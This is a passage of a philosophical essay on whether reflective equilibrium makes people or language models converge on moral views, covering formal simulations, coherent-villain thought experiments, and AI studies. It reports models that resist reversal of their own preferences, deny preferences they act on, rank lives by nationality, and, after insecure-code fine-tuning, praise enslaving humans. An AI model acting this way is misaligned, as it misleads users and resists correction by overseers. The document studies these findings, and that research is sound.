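The three judgments can't all be true, so each person gives up the one they are least sure of. Ana decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley, and adopts the principle that we may never kill one person to save others. (The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson reached a similar conclusion about the bystander in 2008, after defending the opposite view for decades.) Ben keeps both verdicts and looks for a difference between the cases. He settles on the principle that we may redirect an existing threat toward fewer people, but may not use someone's body as a means of rescue.

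Both now have principles that fit their judgments. But they began by agreeing about everything, and reflection led them to disagree about the trolley. They will also disagree about new cases, such as a pilot who can steer a failing plane away from a town and toward a farmhouse.

More evidence won't necessarily bring Ana and Ben back into agreement. Peter Singer argues that our horror at killing someone up close is an evolved emotional response with no moral significance. If this argument lowered their confidence in their judgment about the surgeon to 67%, that judgment would become Ana's weakest but not Ben's. So Ana would switch to saving the greater number in both cases, while Ben would change nothing.

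### A formal model

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium are too vague to show how often this happens. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can follow. A topic is a fixed list of $N$ sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The score of a theory and a set of commitments is

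$$Z=\alpha_A A+\alpha_S S+\alpha_F F$$

where the three weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. Each of the other terms equals $1-x^2$, with a different $x$:

- **Account ($A$)** measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1, each implication that the person hasn't accepted counts as 0.3, and $x$ is the total divided by $N$.
- **Systematicity ($S$)** rewards theories that imply a lot with few principles. Here $x$ is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that the theory implies, including the principles.
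- **Faithfulness ($F$)** measures how far the person has stayed with their initial commitments. Here $x$ is the number they have dropped or reversed, divided by $N$.

The computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. This process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. If the result has the highest possible score and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else, it is a full equilibrium.

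Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences. Someone initially accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop it. The fourth sentence is Ana's principle, that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the verdicts on the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one on the bystander. Two full equilibria compete, and the formulas give these scores:

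| | Adopt Ana's principle and reverse the verdict on the bystander | Keep all three verdicts as separate principles |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.94 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Score with weights 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

With the first set of weights (for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order), the person ends up with a single principle. With the second, they keep what they started with, and their theory is just a list of their verdicts. Freivogel uses both sets in his simulations, and the idea of reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which is right. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own.

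The model doesn't represent how firmly someone holds each commitment, so it would model Ana and Ben identically unless their weights differed. Beisbart and colleagues left firmness out to keep the model simple, but say it would be easy to add.

Different starting points can lead to the same equilibrium. In one set of examples from Beisbart and colleagues, two incompatible principles each explain part of a person's commitments. Three of the four starting points, including one that contains a contradiction, lead to the first principle. From the fourth, which differs from one of the other three in only one of its five commitments, both principles score equally well and the computer selects one at random.

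### Random starting points

Freivogel tested the worry that reflective equilibrium doesn't lead people to the same views by running the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set. The sentences had no content, so there was no correct answer to find.

About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, and the results cover only those. From 77% of these starting points, only one full equilibrium was reachable. From the rest, random choices between equally good options could lead the same person to different equilibria. When each starting point in a pair led to only one equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same 27% of the time.

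Agreement increased when measured by looser standards. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical. This answers critics who think reflection merely preserves disagreement, but the positions in more than two-thirds of the pairs still contradicted each other.

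Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. He ran the model on 30 sets of logical relations, using all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical set, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria, so most combinations of beliefs are ruled out. But in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another. This result is more worrying for someone who wants to know whether a particular act is wrong.

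The weights had a large effect:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs that reached the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, start → end | Typical number of different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

(The starting figures differ because each row includes only the pairs that reached full equilibrium under those weights.) Freivogel attributes most of the increase in agreement to systematicity, since few theories imply a lot with few principles, so people who all want such a theory have few to choose from. That kind of agreement isn't evidence of truth, because it arose here among meaningless sentences and would arise among moral ones even if the correct moral view were complicated.

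### Ten reasoners, one case at a time

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and found much less agreement. Ten simulated people each sort 32 cases into "accept" and "reject". Each case is a string of five yes/no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still be accepted. Some cases also come with an intuition to accept or reject them.

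Each person considers the cases one at a time. When the rule and an intuition disagree, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the case. They never reopen a decided case. This guarantees that each person ends up with a rule that fits all their decisions.

A version with four features shows how people who start with the same rule can end up with different ones. Suppose the cases are lies, and the features are whether the lie is kind, concerns a small matter, harms nobody and is one the listener would agree to. Someone's central case is YYYN, a kind, harmless lie about a small matter, which the listener wouldn't agree to. They accept lies that differ from it in at most one feature. They then encounter NYYY, which seems acceptable but differs in two. Their rule would accept it if they moved the central case to either NYYN or YYYY. Each move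 changes only one feature, but the two new rules each accept five kinds of lie and have only two of these in common.

When the ten people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They diverged less when they started with the same rule, but they still tended to reach different equilibria. They diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because people can resolve each conflict between a rule and an intuition differently. Linking the intuitions to a single feature, as if that feature were a necessary condition, reduced divergence only when intuitions were rare.

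The agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model did well at reaching agreement only when they shared nearly everything: the starting rule, the order of the cases, the number of intuitions, the way they handled conflicts and the features they considered most important. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share all this. Even agents with the same starting rule, intuitions and order of cases could still disagree.

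### Why the results differ

Freivogel compares pairs of simulated people and gives credit for partial agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different equilibria ten people reach. Full agreement was also uncommon in Freivogel's experiment, where only 27% of pairs reached the same equilibrium, and he expects it to be rarer in larger groups.

The rest of the difference comes from how the simulated people reason. In Freivogel's simulations, they see all the sentences at once, so the order of the cases can't matter. They also look for the best theory overall and share a preference for simple theories. In the other model, people know only the cases they have met so far and can never undo an early decision, so small accidents accumulate. Letting them reopen old cases might bring their views closer together, though Baumgaertner and Lassiter didn't test this.

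Algorithms that look for coherent labels fall between the two. Internal coherence maximization, for example, labels claims one at a time from a random start, but it can change earlier labels.

People do not talk to one another in either experiment. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a later study by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which each person's decisions serve as precedents for others. The more people communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. But agreement that people reach by following each other's precedents is weaker evidence than agreement they reach separately.

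Brun and colleagues also describe a proposal by the philosopher Folke Tersman that people should not start from judgments that equally competent people reject. This would make radically different outcomes less likely. But it leaves fewer judgments, and Tersman admits that these are more likely to fit several different sets of principles.

### Would ideal reflection bring people together?

Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles, as if their defenders had been climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also claimed that people would have sufficiently similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This claim mattered to Parfit because he thought we can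 recognize moral truths by reflection, and persistent disagreement under ideal conditions would count against that.

Simulations with random sentences can't refute Parfit's claim, since they contain no moral truths for anyone to recognize. But the claim is also hard to test, because if two careful people still disagree, a defender can always say that something distorted one person's judgment. Testing it requires a list of distorting influences that doesn't depend on who turns out to disagree.

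That list should include the order in which people meet arguments. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect which principles a person ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which order and framing affected the moral judgments of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People who know about such effects can try to correct for them, for instance by going through the arguments again in a different order. But if the two orders lead to different stable views, they need a further reason to prefer one.

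In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether most people would come to the same accurate view of what makes the future good. One argument for optimism is that people already agree on the value of things like health and wealth, and that many of their disputes are really about facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them hides disagreement about the goals. People may also agree only because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will be at most twenty metres apart, but if each walks a hundred miles, they could end up very far from each other.

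Another argument for convergence appeals to moral progress, such as the spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this trend has other explanations, including economic pressure and which countries happened to become powerful. They add that people with modern values will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction.

Forethought's main argument depends on metaethics. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, Forethought thinks reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, though they might not act on them. If morality depends on what each person would value after ideal reflection, it sees little reason to expect agreement, because people also have to choose how to reflect. For example, they must decide how much weight to give initial intuitions compared with simplicity and explanatory power.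 The simulations represent much the same choice with the weights for faithfulness and systematicity, which had a large effect on how often the simulations ended in agreement.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and that at some point they have to decide who to be. If Carlsmith is right, a developer can't avoid making moral choices by telling a model to work out what people would conclude after enough reflection, because someone still has to choose what kind of reflection counts.

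T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, recommends that people who reach different conclusions compare how they got there. Ana and Ben would discover that they disagree about whether the trolley and transplant cases are alike, and one of them might then reconsider. If both remained satisfied with every step, Scanlon would call the result pluralism, in which two conflicting views are equally justified. That may be acceptable to people who want to know what they can reasonably believe, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide which view a model should act on. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath take the lack of convergence as one sign that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify moral views.

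### Language models as a starting point

A language model's starting judgments differ from one person's because it learns from many authors. In a 2022 study, Gregor Betz, who helped design the formal model, and Kyle Richardson trained language models on artificial texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The trained models accepted each sentence roughly as often as the authors did as a group, so the models' own beliefs were inconsistent.

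A small example shows why. Three authors have views about the landlord who kept an overpayment:

| | Keeping money received by mistake is wrong | The landlord received the money by mistake | The landlord acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author is consistent, but most authors accept the principle, most accept the fact, and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. Betz and Richardson reduced such inconsistencies with a form of self-training inspired by reflective equilibrium.

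As with the cycle of three acts, reversing any one of the majority's three answers makes them consistent, but it also turns the compromise into the view of a single author. Reversing the last answer gives exactly the beliefs of author 1, reversing the second gives those of author 2, and reversing the first gives those of author 3. Each answer has the support of two of the three authors, so the model has no reason to be more sure of one than another.

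*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* criticizes earlier formal accounts of reflective equilibrium for using very simple sets of beliefs, usually with no learning. That criticism applies to both simulation studies above, since seven sentences or 32 cases are far less than a language model has learned.

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes the wide version of reflective equilibrium as a guide for developers. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Brophy points out that this process changes only the answers, not the principles. He recommends letting developers revise a principle when it conflicts with firm judgments about cases or with well-supported theories from other fields.

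Brophy accepts that this could lead to several equilibria, and suggests comparing them as scientists compare theories, by their explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the facts. This would eliminate some. But Ana's principle is simpler, while Ben's keeps both of their original verdicts on the cases, so the comparison depends on how much weight to give simplicity and how much to give those verdicts. The same question about weights divided the simulated people. In science, new observations often end such disputes, but it's unclear what would do so here.

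### Agreement among models

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave a wide range of models a survey based on moral foundations theory and compared their answers with those of a representative national sample of people. The models relied on different foundations from people and from one another, and these differences grew with the models' capabilities. This isn't a direct test of convergence, since answering a survey doesn't involve revising one's judgments and principles until they fit together. But it is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone leads to one moral view.

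Reasoners can also agree on verdicts while disagreeing about principles. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 items from the ETHICS dataset. Even when a model gave the same verdict as most people, it tended to give different weight than they did to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. An equilibrium includes principles as well as verdicts, so two reasoners who agree only on verdicts haven't reached the same one. Like Ana and Ben, they may give different verdicts on a new case because their principles differ.

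Sometimes researchers produce the agreement themselves. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several models' judgments of everyday dilemmas into a consensus, then adjusts the models that deviate most to fit it better. This may help make a group of models more consistent, but their agreement after the adjustment is no evidence that the consensus was right.

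Models that learned from similar text aren't independent witnesses, so even agreement that nobody engineered is weak evidence. To see how weak, suppose five models all say that an act is wrong, and we would otherwise give that a 50% chance. Let $r$ be the chance that a single model is right. On a share $c$ of questions, all five repeat whatever verdict dominates their common training text, and this verdict is right with the same probability $r$. On the other questions they judge independently. The probability that the act is wrong is then

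$$\frac{c\,r+(1-c)\,r^5}{c\,r+(1-c)\,r^5+c\,(1-r)+(1-c)(1-r)^5}$$

With $r=0.6$, it falls quickly as $c$ rises:

| Share of questions on which all five repeat the common text | Probability that they are right when they all agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

Even a small amount of shared dependence has a large effect, because independent models rarely all agree, while models that repeat the same text always do. When five models agree, the shared text is often the reason. Shared text may also explain why four models gave similar average rankings of moral wrongs in an earlier experiment.

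Models trained on text with little in common would provide a better test. A developer could train one mainly on classical Chinese writing and another on modern English, then have each revise its judgments and principles without seeing the other's answers. Each model should do this several times, with the cases in different orders, because if a model's final views vary between runs, the two models would sometimes disagree regardless of their training text. If the two models' final views were closer than their initial ones, Parfit's claim would gain some support. However, the models might have converged only because both preferred principles that were easy to state. The developer would have to rule this out, since that preference was enough to bring people closer together in Freivogel's simulations, which used meaningless sentences.

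## Coherent but monstrous moral outlooks

If careful reflection can lead to several different moral outlooks, some of them may be terrible. As already shown, reversing every verdict in a consistent set leaves the set consistent. A defender of coherence could reply that nobody would still hold the reversed verdicts after thinking them through. Philosophers have therefore imagined people who do, and whose values fit together so well that no further reflection would change them.

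### Four thought experiments

The best known of these characters is Caligula, from Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*. He is loosely based on the Roman emperor, and his one aim in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows exactly what his victims feel, has considered other ways to live, and makes no mistakes in his reasoning.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He doesn't think that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, or that somebody else will feel it. He harms only himself, but his preference seems mistaken, and consistency alone can't explain why.

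In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare imagines showing a Nazi convincing evidence that he is the son of Jewish parents. Most Nazis would then find a reason to spare themselves, which would show that they didn't really accept their principle. The Nazi whom Hare calls a fanatic would say that he and his family should go to the camps too.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath challenge reflective equilibrium with the example of someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. If he holds this view calmly and has nothing to gain from it, it meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. He could then apply the method without error and end with a principle that requires random killing. Kelly and McGrath think it would still be unreasonable for him to believe that principle.

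### The checks they pass

| Outlook | Same verdict after rewording | Transitive ranking | Like cases treated alike | Cases fit principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula | yes | yes | only if others may torture him | yes |
| The man indifferent to Tuesdays | yes, if he knows the date | yes | yes | yes |
| The fanatic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The random killer | yes | yes | yes | yes, if he won't give up the judgment |

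Transitivity is the easiest check to pass, because anyone who ranks outcomes by a single number has a transitive ranking, whatever the number measures. Caligula ranks outcomes by how much other people suffer, and Parfit's man ranks them by how much pain he will feel on days other than Tuesday, so both pass.

Caligula has more trouble with universalizability, the requirement to judge like cases alike. If he says he may torture other people but they may not torture him, he has to name a general difference between himself and them. But he can avoid this by accepting that they may torture him, while doing his best to stop them. He might also have no view about what other people may do, since Gibbard's example concerns what Caligula himself has reason to do.

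Parfit's man passes the same check because being a Tuesday is a general feature that many days share. A developer could make him fail by adding a rule that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. That rule is plausible, but it is a claim about value, not logic.

The random killer is consistent, but he may not be coherent in the stronger sense. Suppose he condemns killing for money, revenge or fun, as most people do. None of these verdicts supports a duty to kill at random, so a method that rewards mutual predictability would probably remove that duty. Caligula's verdicts all follow from one principle, as do the fanatic's, so neither has an odd verdict to remove. Requiring coherence as well as consistency would therefore probably exclude the random killer but not these more systematic villains.

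### The argument from coherent villains

1. Someone could hold a monstrous outlook that is fully coherent, even with complete knowledge of the non-moral facts.
2. Such an outlook passes every formal check, meaning every check that doesn't itself contain a moral claim.
3. The outlook is mistaken.
4. Therefore, passing every formal check isn't enough to make an outlook correct.

This argument goes further than the underdetermination argument, which showed only that at most one of several conflicting outlooks can be entirely correct. A relativist could answer the underdetermination argument by saying that each outlook is correct for the person who holds it. To give the same answer here, the relativist has to say that Caligula's outlook is correct for Caligula.

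### Could Caligula be fully coherent?

If Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone. Roughly, she argues that people ask whether their desires give them reasons to act, and answer by appeal to how they see themselves, for instance as a parent or, in Caligula's case, an emperor. These roles matter to someone only because, as a human being, they need reasons to act on. Anyone who values anything must therefore value their own humanity. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public, so a person can't treat their own humanity as a source of reasons while ignoring everyone else's.

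The last step is the weakest, because Caligula can agree that his victim's humanity gives the victim a reason to escape but deny that it gives Caligula a reason to stop. David Enoch has a different objection, which would apply even if every step worked. Even if nobody can count as an agent without valuing humanity, Caligula could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", someone who does everything agents do except value humanity. He would then need a reason to be an agent, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't give him one.

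Walden describes the dispute as one about what makes normative judgments correct. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard and Julia Markovits think correctness comes from practical reason as such, which is the same in everyone. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street and James Lenman think practical reason as such is not enough to determine which judgments are correct, and that the rest comes from what each person happens to value.

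Hare tried to rule out most fanatics without Korsgaard's premises. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argues that people who fully understand what a victim goes through will form a preference, as strong as the victim's, not to go through it themselves if they were in the victim's place. Suppose a fanatic has 1,000 victims, each as averse to persecution as he is keen on it. He must weigh 1,000 such preferences against his own, so to justify the persecution he would have to want it more than 1,000 times as strongly as he does. Hare accepts that the persecution would be right if anyone had so strong a desire, but he thinks no one does.

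Elstein, in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, defends Hare's theory in its most ambitious form and argues that its expressivist, Kantian and utilitarian parts depend on one another. Caligula challenges the step from understanding to preference. He understands his victims' pain perfectly, and that pain is what he enjoys about torturing them.

These arguments matter to developers because, if they work, a consistency check could detect a villain's moral outlook. But a checker could apply Korsgaard's argument only if someone first programmed in the premise that reasons are public, and a checker based on Hare's argument would have to give every person's preferences equal weight. A model that didn't accept these premises could reject them and still pass all the other checks.

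A more modest reply is that coherent villains are possible but very unlikely. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, points out that the historical Caligula killed on a whim and showed no sign of being well informed or reflective, so he may well have been mistaken by his own standards. An ideally coherent Caligula would know that other people will condemn and punish him, and could think of many other ways to enjoy himself. Street says that such a person, if we imagine him accurately, would seem more like a visitor from another planet than a human being.

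This is more reassuring about people, who share an evolutionary history and many needs, than about language models, which have no such history. But language models did learn from human writing, so how reassured we can be about them depends on what they learned from it.

### Is Caligula mistaken?

Street accepts that Caligula is possible and that he passes every formal check, but she denies that he is mistaken in the sense realists intend. On her view, someone's judgment about their reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from their own evaluative standpoint (all their values taken together) in light of the non-moral facts. People often misjudge their reasons. In Hopster's example, Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered, and the order conflicts with things she already cares about. Caligula has no such conflict to discover, so on Street's view he is right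 that he has reason to torture.

On Street's view, other people still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, because his victims matter to them. But Michael Bratman objects that most of us also think Caligula has no reason to torture people, however wholeheartedly he endorses doing it.

Hopster questions whether most of us think this. In one experiment he cites, participants considered whether it is acceptable to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, and whether it is acceptable to have a first-trimester abortion. Most classed both questions as moral, but they treated the first as having an objective answer in 60–85% of cases and the second in only 15%. In another experiment, people were less inclined to say that one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken when the two sides came from very different cultures, and even less inclined when one side came from outer space. So if Caligula is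 as strange as Street says, most people may not think he is mistaken.

Nobody had tested a case like Caligula's when Hopster wrote, and he warns against overinterpreting this research. The research also addresses only part of Bratman's objection. It may show that ordinary people are less committed to realism than philosophers assume, but it can't show that Caligula has a reason to torture.

Hopster proposes calling a moral judgment objective to the degree that it follows from many different standpoints. "Torture for fun is wrong" follows from nearly every human standpoint, so it is about as objective as moral judgments get. He suggests that fully coherent people with very bizarre values shouldn't count as moral agents, which would make the judgment fully objective. But this achieves unanimity by excluding whoever disagrees, and a coherent fanatic could exclude us on the same grounds.

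Street's view also has an awkward implication for a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his earlier racism. If his old values were fully coherent, he was not mistaken at the time. Hopster replies that this would be an odd case, because either the man's old values contained a reason to reject racism that he hadn't noticed, or he is confused to blame his former self for missing a reason he didn't have. The first possibility is probably true of most real Klansmen. In the second, many people would think he did have a reason, the harm to black people, whether or not anything in his values pointed to it.

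### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Street also defends Parfit's man, in a paper called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She distinguishes two versions of him.

In the first version, his attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's agony, but when Tuesday comes he cares about it very much. He isn't fully consistent over time, so somebody could exploit him. Suppose he has a mild pain scheduled for Wednesday. On Monday he will pay a little to replace it with agony on Tuesday. Once Tuesday begins, he will pay to change it back, so he ends up with the original pain and less money.

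In the second version, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy and asks us to imagine in detail how, every Tuesday, he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He doesn't suffer from the pain in the usual way, so his choice begins to look sensible.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that this changes the example. If Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, he is choosing to have his pains when they won't bother him, which anyone might do, rather than choosing worse suffering because of the day it falls on. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain.

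Chappell therefore proposes a third version in which the man's experiences are the same on every day of the week and only his preferences mention Tuesday. To make sure that nothing else differs, we can offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

- intense suffering on Tuesday, while he falsely believes that it is Wednesday
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer as much as anyone would, and Chappell thinks he is then as irrational as he first appeared.

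Street could accept that the man would choose Tuesday and still insist that he makes no mistake. But she could no longer make this seem reasonable by saying that he doesn't really suffer. Chappell's version passes the formal checks, so the only case against it is our conviction that the day of the week can't matter in this way. Someone who is more certain of that conviction than of any theory of reasons will accept premise 3, at least for Parfit's man.

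### What follows for each metaethical view

Moral realists can accept the whole argument, because they think Caligula is mistaken about a moral fact and that coherence is at best evidence of such facts. But a coherent fanatic would be just as confident as they are, so they need some reason to trust their own starting judgments more than his.

Expressivists can also hold that Caligula is mistaken even if he is coherent. Gibbard, an expressivist, denies that Caligula has a reason to torture. When expressivists call Caligula mistaken, they express their own opposition to what he does, and they can oppose it whether or not he is coherent. But they can't show him an error that he would recognize.

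Kantian constructivists reject premise 1, and Humean constructivists reject premise 3. On the Humean view, coherence together with the facts is enough to make a judgment correct, but only relative to someone's standpoint. If a language model has a standpoint at all, making its verdicts coherent would at most make them correct about what the model has reason to do. People who ask it for advice want to know what they have reason to do, and that depends on their own values. So even on Street's view, a developer can't conclude that a coherent model gives its users correct moral advice.

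*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a related worry about any view on which the conclusions of moral inquiry are correct just because the inquiry ends there. On such a view, if an inquirer adopted an absurd goal, like making as many bricks as possible, and stuck to it, that goal would become the right one. A developer who trains a model for coherence and accepts whatever moral outlook results has set up an inquiry of this kind.

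### Coherent preferences in larger models

Some evidence suggests that language models can become more coherent while keeping preferences that most people would reject. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, written for the study, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". It presented 23 models with many pairs of these states, in both orders, asked which state they would prefer, and fitted a numerical utility to each state.

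The more capable the model, as measured by a standard test of knowledge, the more decisive its preferences were and the better they fitted the utilities. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of states formed a cycle. Random answers would give 25%, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

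The result seems to conflict with the many intransitive sets that Wasson and colleagues found, but the two measures differ. A set of seven acts contains 35 triples, and one cycle makes the whole set intransitive. If 1% of triples were cyclic, independently of one another, about 30% of such sets would contain a cycle. Wasson and colleagues also grouped acts of similar severity, which makes the comparisons harder.

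To find out how models trade off lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people involved. For $N$ people of kind $X$, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

The researchers then calculated how many people in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. It valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, GPT-4o may deny it.

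That denial makes GPT-4o's moral outlook incoherent, because its stated principle conflicts with its choices. A checker that compared the two would find the conflict, but the model could resolve it either by choosing differently or by openly endorsing the preference for Japanese lives.

It is encouraging that the more capable models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although some exceptions remained. But they were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, which is less reassuring.

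### Doubts about the measurements

The exchange rates are less solid than they look. Suppose that two groups have the same slope $a$ in the formula. Setting their utilities equal gives

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y}=e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

A small slope means that the number of people has little effect on the model's judgments. If the gap between $b_Y$ and $b_X$ is 0.5, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 with a slope of 1, but about 12 to 1 with a slope of 0.2. So a slight preference for one country can look like contempt for another when the model's main failing is that its judgments barely depend on the number of people.

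The question may also have misled the models. It described the two options as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, which isn't the same as asking whom it would save. The models could answer only "A" or "B", so a model that valued all lives equally had no way to indicate that, and any small association with a country's name could decide its answer.

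Another problem is that averaging over both orders hides presentation flips. If a model always chooses the first option, averaging prevents this from favouring either state, but the resulting preference of exactly 50% looks like indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that measurements of models' cultural preferences can be very sensitive to small changes in method, including how the options are presented.

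These criticisms weaken the claim that GPT-4o holds a settled view about the worth of Americans. They do less to weaken the more general point that measures of coherence are separate from the content of the preferences, since a model could have no cycles in its preferences and still rank lives by nationality.

### From bad code to bad character

In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, nobody had tried to give the models bad values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow task, in which it answers requests for code with insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained no moral opinions. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave such answers about 20%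 of the time, while the original model never did.

The apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but didn't become broadly worse. This suggests that the model trained without that context had learned something like "I am the sort of assistant that harms people", and not just a way of writing code.

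OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal feature that was active on text from morally dubious characters and strongly affected whether a model misbehaved in this way. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reported that researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by penalizing changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, the model behaved badly in general, which was the more efficient way to fit the training data.

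Bad behaviour on one topic therefore helps to predict bad behaviour on others, at least as these models represent it. We would expect this if a villainous outlook can be coherent. But Betley and colleagues' model was not consistent. It still gave good answers most of the time, so rewarding agreement among its answers might even improve it.

A model can also behave badly while still giving correct moral verdicts. It can recommend fraud yet answer "yes" when asked whether fraud is wrong, just as Gibbard's Caligula might agree that everyone calls torture wrong and keep torturing people. These experiments mostly measured what models said and recommended in open conversation, so they don't show that the models' moral verdicts changed as much as their behaviour did.

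### Can monstrous verdicts predict one another?

Suppose a pretrained model has learned from its training text both ordinary morality and an inverted morality that gives the opposite verdict on every case. Before it sees any labels, it assigns ordinary morality 999 times the probability of the inverted one. Under either outlook, it can predict each label with 95% probability.

If 1,000 cases have inverted labels, any 999 of them make clear which outlook produced them, so the model gives the remaining inverted label a probability of 95%. The mutual predictability score is $1000\times\ln 0.95\approx-51$, the same as for the ordinary labels. The model's strong prior toward ordinary morality doesn't affect the score, because each label is predicted from others that already identify the outlook.

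The joint probability that Qiu and colleagues use counts the initial preference only once. The ordinary labels take about 74 bits to describe and the inverted ones about 84. The difference stays at 10 bits however many cases we add.

The result of internal coherence maximization would then depend on its random starting labels. In this toy model, each inverted label makes the inverted outlook 19 times as likely relative to the ordinary one, and each ordinary label does the reverse. If six or more of the eight starting labels are inverted, the model assigns the inverted outlook a higher probability and labels the next case to match it. This happens in about one run in seven.

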